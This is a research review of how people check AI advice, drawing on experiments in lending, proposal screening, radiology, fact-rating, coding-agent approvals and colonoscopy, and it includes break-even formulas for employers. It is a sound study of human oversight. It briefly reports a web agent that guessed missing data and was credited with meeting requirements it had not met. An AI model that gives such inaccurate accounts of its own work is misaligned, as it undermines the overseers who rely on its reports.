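Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as lenders using an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. They could also see explanations, which sometimes revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

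These lenders seem to have left explanations unopened because they preferred not to know something that might have made them feel obliged to give up money, and not simply to save effort. A bank that measured effort by counting unopened explanations would mistake this for laziness.

In a second experiment, Chan found that people also undervalued explanations that, combined with what they already knew, would have made their decisions more accurate. The economic models assume that a person knows what a check is worth. If analysts make the same mistake as these participants, they will check too little however good the AI is.

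### Screening innovation proposals

For *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures. They randomly chose 48 of the 531 entries to its 2024 health challenge. Screeners used five criteria to decide whether each entry was good enough to go forward. Solve's staff consider three of the criteria objective (for example, whether the entrant has built a prototype) and two subjective (for example, whether the entry deserves a reviewer's time).

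Of the 228 screeners, 72 were experts (Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 were students and recent graduates. Together they made 3,002 decisions. Each worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the entry on each criterion, or that recommendation with GPT-4's written reasons.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
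|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with GPT-4, all entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when GPT-4 recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when GPT-4 recommended rejecting | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Entries passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The first column shows how often screeners without AI agreed with GPT-4's recommendations, which they couldn't see. Given the rates at which GPT-4 and these screeners passed entries, they would have agreed about 46% of the time by chance. The decisions screeners made without AI therefore had little in common with GPT-4's, and the AI changed many decisions.

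The written reasons mattered only for subjective criteria. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on subjective grounds, 24% of screeners without AI also rejected it, compared with 44% of those who saw only the recommendation and 56% of those who also saw the reasons. On objective grounds, the figures were 59%, 82% and 79%. A well-written argument has more influence on subjective criteria because screeners can't verify from the application whether an idea deserves a reviewer's time, as they can verify whether there is a prototype.

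### Did the screeners work less?

Screeners took about as long with AI as without it. The estimated differences were two seconds or less per entry, give or take about eight seconds. But Lane and colleagues showed screeners a countdown of two and a half minutes to keep the time per entry similar, so the AI had little chance to change that time.

Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. The number of clicks didn't differ clearly between conditions (p = 0.09). They report that when GPT-4 rejected an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they had seen its reasons.

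Their published coefficients show the opposite. For these entries, screeners who clicked about 2.7 times as much had pass rates 39 percentage points lower without AI, 22 points lower with recommendations and 11 points lower with reasons. Passing one of these entries meant overriding GPT-4, so screeners who clicked more agreed with it more often in all three conditions.

The relationship was weaker with AI, perhaps because screeners without it had to search an entry to discover that it lacked a prototype, while those with it could reject the entry at a glance. If so, AI crowded out effort. But screeners chose how much to click, and those who clicked most may have been stricter judges anyway.

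Eye tracking shows more directly what people attend to. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew participants' gaze away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging and towards the explanation. Participants accepted about as much of the AI's advice as before and were no more confident in their decisions. Screeners may have done something similar, spending as long on each entry but less of that time on the application.

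### Did the reasons make decisions worse?

Lane and colleagues had outside judges rate the entries separately to test whether the passed entries were better than the rejected ones. The judges rated passed entries higher on impact, by 0.21 points without AI, 0.36 with recommendations and 0.29 with reasons. The gaps on feasibility were 0.26, 0.42 and 0.44, in the same order. Both kinds of AI seem to have improved the screening, and the differences between them are small compared with the uncertainty.

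The conclusions differ between versions of the study. The working paper reports that recommendations alone did better than either unaided screening or recommendations with reasons. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference version, reports that both kinds of AI beat unaided screening and that the reasons added nothing. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a revised version that found a benefit only from recommendations without reasons. According to this version, the reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced.

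Wright concludes that people stop checking when they read the AI's reasons. The times and clicks reported in the working paper don't show this. Screeners could have checked as much as before but found the reasons persuasive. Wright also describes all 228 screeners as experienced, although most were students.

Written explanations seem to make people follow an AI more without making them more accurate. In another large experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on the AI's predictions but barely changed their accuracy, however persuasive the explanations were.

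### Radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI's estimates were based only on the X-ray. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

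The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet on average their diagnoses improved when they saw the clinical history but not when they saw the AI's predictions.

Reduced effort is an unlikely explanation. Radiologists took about as long with the AI as without it, although they had no time limit and could have hurried. Their diagnoses also improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. If they had relaxed because the AI seemed reliable, we would expect the harm mainly in cases where it was confident.

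The radiologists took the AI into account, since their own estimates moved towards its predictions. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the poor results to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray they were looking at.

These mistakes explain how radiologists can trust an AI too little on average and still make errors by following it. In an example with invented numbers, a disease has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the evidence. A radiologist combines probabilities as in the fact-checking model, giving her own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of 0.6.

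| | Her own estimate | AI's estimate | Correct combined estimate | Her combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has evidence she lacks | 12% | 95% | 72% | 44% |
| AI has only evidence she has already used | 40% | 70% | 40% | 53% |

In the first case, she should conclude that the disease is probably present, but she doesn't raise her estimate enough. In the second, she has already taken everything on the X-ray into account, along with a clinical history that makes the disease less likely. She should keep her estimate of 40%, but she counts the X-ray twice and ends up above 50%. Giving the AI more weight would correct the first error but make the second one worse.

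A radiologist who gives the AI only modest weight will still change her mind on close calls, and some of those changes will be mistakes. An experimenter who looks only at cases where the AI is wrong will see these mistakes and may conclude that radiologists trust the AI too much, even though they may trust it too little over all cases.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left either to the AI or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. Far more cases would be best handled by a radiologist with AI if radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own evidence correctly. Training that only warned them against relying on the AI wouldn't achieve this, because they would give even less weight to evidence they don't have themselves.

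The gain from clinical history suggests that experts benefit more from new information than from a second opinion on information they already have. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, found something similar in hiring. Their AI interviewed job applicants and wrote a report on each one, which gave recruiters facts that weren't in the résumé. Of the candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw the reports, 46% passed a final interview with a manager, compared with 29% of those shortlisted by recruiters without the reports. The managers didn't know which recruiters had seen the reports.

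Recruiters on that platform rarely open the interview video or transcript behind a report, so they seem to do little checking. They still choose better candidates than they would without the AI. More checking might have improved their choices further, but Aka and colleagues didn't test this.

### Raters who outgrew their assistant

AI developers pay people to rate their models' output, and some now give these raters an AI assistant. This is a form of amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested it at Google DeepMind by asking online workers whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. The workers could search the web, and most also had an assistant based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave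 a verdict with a confidence level.

On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time and unaided raters 75.1%. Jain and colleagues therefore focused on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident and people had more to add. The assistant was right on only 60.5% of these. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its output.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
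|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% figure is unpublished but follows from the overall accuracy and the assistant's accuracy. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts did much better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong. Those who saw only search results and quotations also did better when it was right, but did not do detectably worse when it was wrong. The quotations could be useful even when the assistant had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

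Every form of assistance made raters slower, so those who saw the wrong verdicts were misled even though they spent more time on each sentence. They may have spent that time reading the assistant's argument instead of searching for themselves, as the nurse-scheduling study would suggest.

Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. These raters worked more slowly, but they were no more accurate overall, and wrong verdicts still misled them. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, people who could earn more accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The rating results fit persuasion or anchoring better than a sensible decision to save effort, though the raters may have thought 80% was out of reach on sentences this hard.

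### When the raters improved

Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. On the hard sentences, unaided accuracy had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference to accuracy. Raters who saw everything, including the assistant's confidence, were less accurate than unaided raters, at 70.0% (p = 0.004).

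The first set of results helps explain why. Showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy by about 15 points on the 60.5% of sentences where the assistant was right, which added about 9 points overall. It lowered their accuracy by about 16 points on the rest, which subtracted 6 to 7 points overall. The net gain of about 2.5 points was small enough to be due to chance. Better raters can gain less from the assistant when it is right, because they would often have been right anyway, and can lose more when it is wrong. The same assistant can therefore go from raising raters' accuracy to lowering it as the raters improve, even if its own accuracy stays the same.

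This is nearly the reverse of the recruiter experiment, which varied the AI rather than the people using it. It suggests that an employer should compare the AI's accuracy with that of the people using it on the cases they handle, because an AI that is right 88% of the time overall can be unreliable on the cases that are hardest for it.

The raters' improvement wasn't randomised, however, and some of it may have come from weaker raters leaving the pool. Raters could also take part in more than one condition of the later experiment, so some of those working unaided may have already learned from the assistant.

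The harm was also small when people rated only the hard sentences and the AI decided the rest. In the later experiment, combining the AI's decisions with the raters' majority view gave an accuracy on the full set of 90.3% when raters were unaided and 88.9% when they saw everything. Both results were more accurate than the AI alone.

### Experts and novices

Lane and colleagues say that GPT-4 influenced experts and non-experts about equally. They base this mainly on the share of entries each group passed, which can hide a difference between the groups. Someone who follows the AI closely will pass more entries when it recommends passing and fewer when it recommends rejecting, and these effects partly cancel out. Their separate estimates for each kind of recommendation show how much more often each group agreed with GPT-4 when its members could see the advice.

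| GPT-4's recommendation | Reasons shown | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | No | +7 points | +14 points |
| Pass | Yes | +3 points | +16 points |
| Reject on objective grounds | No | +19 points | +23 points |
| Reject on objective grounds | Yes | +16 points | +25 points |
| Reject on subjective grounds | No | +12 points | +23 points |
| Reject on subjective grounds | Yes | +27 points | +34 points |

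Students moved further towards GPT-4 than experts did in all six comparisons, although only the gap in the second row is statistically clear on its own. Averaged over all decisions, students moved about 7 points further than experts when no reasons were given and about 10 points further when they were. Students also spent about 13 seconds less on each entry. Most students took part for course credit, while the experts worked for the competition or had links to it, so the differences may reflect motivation as well as knowledge.

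Following the AI more closely may be reasonable for a novice, who has less knowledge of her own to disregard. Radiologists gained nothing from the AI on average. They did better with it when they were unsure of a diagnosis and worse when they were confident. Lay fact-checkers, who knew little about most of the statements they judged, became more accurate when they saw an AI's estimates. In both cases, the AI seems to have helped most where people knew the least, although the tasks and the AIs were different.

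Expertise doesn't protect people from bad advice. Even experts rejected far more entries on subjective grounds after reading GPT-4's reasons. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study of primary care physicians and lay people in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good. Experts may resist an AI more often than novices do, but they are sometimes wrong to, as when the experienced recruiters overrode a nearly perfect AI.

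## Usage records, interviews and surveys

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours at most and assigned people a task, whereas records of ordinary use cover months of work that people chose themselves. But in these records, the tasks, the users and the AI models can all change at the same time. If programmers check the AI's work less in December than they did in August, the AI may have become more accurate, or the programmers may have learned where it tends to go wrong or moved on to projects where mistakes matter less.

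### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run programs as well as answer questions. It asks for approval before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval, and users can interrupt it while it works. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of Claude's turns to about 9%.

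Anthropic interprets the fall in approvals as a change in how people supervise, not a reduction in oversight. People who approve each step can reject a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when something goes wrong.

The interruptions are weak evidence that people were watching carefully, though. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, only 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input from them. And interruptions show only the problems people noticed, so nobody can calculate what share they caught without knowing how many they missed.

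The experienced users may have been unusual from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Comparing these people with newcomers doesn't show how a typical user changes over time.

Data from Anthropic staff test the effort claim more directly. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the number of interventions, like the follow rate, would change even if people watched just as closely, because a better agent needs less correction.

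Greater accuracy probably doesn't fully explain why the agent works more independently. From October 2025 to January 2026, its longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, whereas Anthropic would have expected a jump at each new model release if only the models' abilities mattered. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it bigger jobs, though the growth could also have been smooth because users took weeks to notice that a new model was better.

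### How much checking goes into an approval

How much people lose by automating approvals depends on how carefully they would have reviewed the requests themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The company concludes that many people approve actions by reflex. It had an interest in that conclusion because it was announcing an automated replacement for these requests. The percentages don't establish it, since most actions are safe and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. She might reject a plan simply because she preferred another approach.

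A test with 1,053 paid testers is more convincing. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This looks like automation complacency, although testers who reached 50 requests may simply have been the fastest clickers. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own.

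If people are nearly as inattentive on their own projects, switching to automatic approval saves many clicks with little loss of checking. Oversight could improve if they used the saved time to watch the agent, or it could disappear. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission requests switched off, and the records can't show whether anyone was looking at the screen.

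People seem more involved when they use an AI in conversation. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers study about 250,000 Claude conversations and coding sessions from April and May of that year. A Stanford group found that people directed the work in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output rather than copying it. The researchers couldn't read the conversations and saw only totals for the categories Claude had sorted them into. The records also end when the user leaves, so someone who spends an hour checking a reply elsewhere looks the same as someone who forwards it immediately.

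### After a success and after a failure

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. Participants described checking less when they were in a hurry, when the task was unimportant, or after repeated success. One checked the system's work at first, then left the work to it after deciding that it was "doing a good job". Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

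These accounts support the effort claim, but they fit more than one explanation for reduced checking. Some people knew they were checking less and thought the task didn't deserve more effort, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. The researchers asked specifically about such occasions, so the interviews can't show how common they are.

In the second part of the study, 36 people used a coding agent on six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a mistake that an automatic test caught, and in the last two it contained a mistake that the test missed. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes for which the researchers had results.

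People fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful but that the effect fades quickly. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.046), but only six people had a correct task in between, and the drop is implausibly large. People fixed about 39% of hidden mistakes that came before the visible failure in the same round, so if their extra care had simply worn off, they should have returned to about that rate.

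In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but many only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to review its own code. In 35 cases their checks produced evidence of the mistake, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of hidden mistakes, up from 28%, though they were no more likely than before to do extra checks. Their checks had become better targeted, perhaps partly through practice.

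A count of checks would have missed this improvement, and a count of keystrokes would have been worse because it might have made the most careful people look idle. People who fixed a hidden mistake went without typing for 62% of the task on average, compared with 43% for those who didn't. They also spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Participants' confidence was little help in identifying uncorrected mistakes, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a hidden mistake in place.

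Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed. Employers therefore can't assume that someone who has used Claude Code for hundreds of sessions is good at supervising it.

### A clearer record of the agent's work

In the economic models, people catch more errors when checking takes less work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to make it easier to check an agent that uses a web browser. Such agents leave a trace, a record of their steps with explanations and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

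The first study used the ordinary trace. In one task, the agent had to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In the second study, which compared three ways of summarising the trace, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's general approach seemed reasonable.

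For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
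|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, people caught errors about 15% faster but didn't catch more of them. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they stopped rejecting two correct answers. They also felt surer of the wrong answers they accepted, perhaps because the display put a green tick beside any requirement the agent said it had met, even if it hadn't. The highlighted routes in the maze experiment, by contrast, exposed the AI's errors. The third study had only 12 people, so it could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy, and the time saved could be due to chance.

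### Confidence in AI and reported thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) also asked about effort in the survey of knowledge workers mentioned earlier, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. They recruited 319 people through the research platform Prolific, all of whom used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly three-quarters were under 35. The participants supplied 936 usable examples of tasks they had done with AI.

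For each example, people rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves on five-point scales. They also reported whether they had thought critically, and whether the AI had made kinds of mental work such as recalling facts or judging quality more or less effortful. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. They also tended to report less effort when they had more confidence in the AI.

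We would expect this if people work less when they believe their AI is accurate. But Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the AI was right, and the link between confidence and thinking could have other causes. People may be most confident in AI on simple tasks that need little thought. The analysis adjusted for whether the AI was creating something, providing information or giving advice, but each of these can be easy or hard. Thinking could also affect confidence, since someone who examines an AI's work closely will find more mistakes and may lose confidence in it.

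To report how much effort AI had saved them, respondents also had to estimate how much effort the same task would have taken without it. People seem to be poor at such estimates. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,691 people and simple tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted that AI would save about 56 seconds per task, but people who did the tasks saved only about 7.5 seconds, a saving that could be due to chance. Predictions of mental effort were accurate for work with AI but too high for work without it. If Lee's respondents made the same mistake, they overstated how much effort AI had saved them. But they were remembering real tasks, not predicting new ones, so their answers may have been more accurate.

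### Lost skill or less effort

People who have worked with AI for a while may do worse when it is taken away, either because they have lost skill or because they are making less effort. An employer would need to provide practice if they can no longer find errors however hard they try, or a reason to look harder if they could find the errors but don't look closely enough. The programmers who learned less about a new library when they had an AI assistant are a different case, because they had never had the skill.

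The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

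The researchers concluded that there was a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, though commentators usually describe it as lost skill. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told GI & Hepatology News in an article on The Hospitalist's website, and a few months seems a short time for such experienced people to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. They may have become used to waiting for the AI to point things out and so searched less actively without it. This wouldn't be the rational saving of effort that the economic models describe, because a rational doctor would have gone back to searching as carefully as before when there was no AI to find what they missed.

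The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the researchers didn't randomise anything, so a difference in patients or season between the two periods, or a longer trend, may explain the fall.

A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a broader category than adenomas.

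| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors, adenomas | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors, polyps | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors, polyps | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues detected no change in either group between the period before the AI and the period after it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, which is below that interval, so the Norwegian doctors' detection rate probably didn't fall as much, though it may still have fallen.

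The experienced Norwegians had gained no detectable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. They also stopped using it before the final period, whereas the Polish doctors worked without it while their centres still used it routinely. Switching back and forth could sustain a habit of relying on AI.

Neither study can separate skill from effort, because losing either would lower the detection rate. To tell them apart, researchers could show recordings of colonoscopies to doctors who have used AI for months and to similar doctors who haven't, and pay some doctors in each group for every adenoma they find. If payment closed the gap between the groups, the doctors who had used AI would still have the skill. If they searched as long and hard as the others and still missed more, they would probably need practice to regain the skill.

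## When lost effort outweighs better advice

When an employer replaces one AI with a better one, the combined accuracy of staff and AI rises if the new AI avoids more errors than the staff stop catching. The employer can therefore work out how much checking it can lose before accuracy falls, even though it can rarely tell whether staff check less because they have lost skill, attention or interest.

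### The break-even catch rate

The joint-accuracy formula, A × (1 − f) + (1 − A) × c, shows how far a reviewer's catch rate can fall before a more accurate AI lowers joint accuracy. Suppose she works with a 75% accurate AI (A), overrides 5% of its correct recommendations (f) and catches 60% of its errors (c). Her joint accuracy is 71.25% + 15% = 86.25%. With an 85% accurate AI and the same false override rate, she gets 80.75% of cases right by accepting correct recommendations, so she needs another 5.5 percentage points to match her earlier accuracy. Errors now make up 15% of cases, so the upgrade lowers joint accuracy only if her catch rate falls from 60% to below about 37% (5.5 / 15).

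In general, if AI accuracy rises from A₁ to A₂ and the old catch rate was c₁, the new catch rate has to be at least:

[(1 − A₁) × c₁ − (A₂ − A₁) × (1 − f)] / (1 − A₂)

If the result is negative, joint accuracy rises even if the reviewer catches no errors. The result is negative when her old catch rate was below 1 − f times the share of the old AI's errors that the new AI avoids. The table applies both rules to four upgrades, with f at 5%.

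| Upgrade | Share of old errors avoided | Catch rate needed afterwards, if it was 60% before | Old catch rate below which the upgrade is safe even with no catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 80% | 20% | 51% | 19% |
| 75% to 85% | 40% | 37% | 38% |
| 90% to 95% | 50% | 25% | 47.5% |
| 95% to 99% | 80% | none | 76% |

Upgrading an AI from 95% to 99% accuracy avoids four in five of its errors, so a reviewer who used to catch 60% of errors can stop catching them altogether without lowering joint accuracy. But if an exceptionally good reviewer caught 90% of the old AI's errors and none of the new one's, and overrode 5% of the good advice from each, joint accuracy would fall by 0.7 points.

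That combination is unlikely, though, because someone who has stopped checking has little reason to override anything. If she accepts every recommendation from the 99% AI, she is right 99% of the time. With the 95% AI, she would have been right only 95.25% of the time even if she had caught every error, because she wrongly overrode 5% of its correct recommendations.

A simpler test for employers is therefore whether the new AI alone is at least as accurate as the reviewer and the old AI were together. If it is, blind acceptance does no harm. In the first example, the new AI would have to be at least 86.25% accurate, so the 85% AI falls just short.

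A reviewer who relaxes may also override good advice less often, which makes an upgrade safer than the table suggests. If her false override rate fell from 5% to 2% when she moved from the 75% AI to the 85% AI, she would break even by catching only 20% of its errors. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode good advice far more often. At the false override rate worked out earlier, those with the 85% AI would have had to catch roughly 60% of its errors, instead of 52%, to match the group with the 75% AI.

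When an AI is very accurate, needless overrides matter more than missed errors. Catching every error of a 99% accurate AI adds one percentage point to joint accuracy, but an increase of just over one point in the share of correct answers that people override cancels that gain. An employer that urges staff to be more suspicious of such an AI could easily lower joint accuracy.

### When the remaining errors are the expensive ones

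The analysis so far treats every error as equally bad. Suppose a 95% accurate AI makes five errors in 100 cases, four that would cost $100 each and one that would cost $10,000. The reviewer catches 60% of both kinds, so the errors she misses cost $4,160 on average. Now suppose a 99% accurate AI avoids the four $100 errors but still makes the $10,000 one. If she accepts every recommendation from the new AI, joint accuracy rises from 93.25% to 99%, but the cost of missed errors rises to $10,000. The upgrade loses money unless her overrides of correct recommendations had cost more than about $1,200 each.

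To allow for this, an employer can weight each error by its cost before using the break-even rule. The upgrade in this example avoids 80% of the errors but less than 4% of the total cost. An AI could plausibly improve this way if its developers had plenty of data on routine cases and very little on rare, dangerous ones. The rare errors may also be ones that no reviewer could have caught, in which case checking less would not let more of them through.

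The stakes also matter in the theoretical model in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, which assumes that removing more uncertainty about a case takes more effort. If only two outcomes are possible, such as a borrower repaying a loan or not, AI advice in this model never lowers the average quality of a rational person's decisions, whatever the stakes. Dell'Acqua's recruiter can do worse with advice because her check takes the same effort however sure she already is. To decide which model to believe, an employer can check whether a nearly certain case takes less time to confirm than a doubtful one.

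With three or more possible truths, advice can do harm in this model too. In one example, a doctor is deciding whether to give a treatment that greatly helps severe cases, slightly helps mild ones and injures patients with a third condition. Advice can make her confident enough to stop testing, even though the tests would have been valuable. In an example with four possible truths, advice draws attention away from the distinctions that matter most. Wherever such harm is possible, advice can be gradually improved in a way that first makes decisions worse and then makes them better, much like Dell'Acqua's U-shape.

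### Pooled results from experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. The experiments appeared in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Each result was expressed as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

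People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

Once the AI outperforms the person, their joint performance is compared with the AI's instead of the person's. A person who overrides good advice will then fall short however hard she works, so a shortfall need not mean that people have become careless. Compared with people working alone, the gain from AI assistance was 0.74 when the AI was the stronger of the two, larger than the overall average. This counts against the joint-accuracy claim as a general tendency, although Vaccaro and colleagues were comparing different experiments and didn't analyse effort.

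Vaccaro and colleagues' sample includes a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, with AIs that were 73% accurate at each. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, and 69% with the AI. On a bird identification task, people alone were right 81% of the time, and 90% with the AI. The AI's accuracy can't explain why people using it did worse than the AI alone on hotel reviews but better on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

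The team behind the 2024 analysis found a shortfall again when it looked at generative AI. Its earlier results had suggested that the problem might be limited to early systems, because studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. For the newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers containing 1,955 results. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that included the AI working alone, the combination did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The agents may have made mistakes, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

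In this newer set, too, AI helped people more when it was stronger than they were. Human-AI combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few for a clear result.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer another explanation for the poor averages. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 described experiments that gave participants the right answers as they worked. Where the AI explained its advice, human–AI combinations beat the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.30 with such feedback and fell short by 0.31 without it. The 0.30 advantage could easily be due to chance, and no experiment had randomly varied the feedback. Still, a worker who never learns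 which recommendations were wrong has little chance of working out how much to check, and many jobs that use AI offer no such feedback.

### A projection to a newer model

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate their fact-checkers would be if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o and had web access. They had both models assess 5,000 of the statements, then used the curve V(x) to predict the fact-checkers' accuracy from the AI's estimates.

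| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Person decides, with the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases between them | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people in the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

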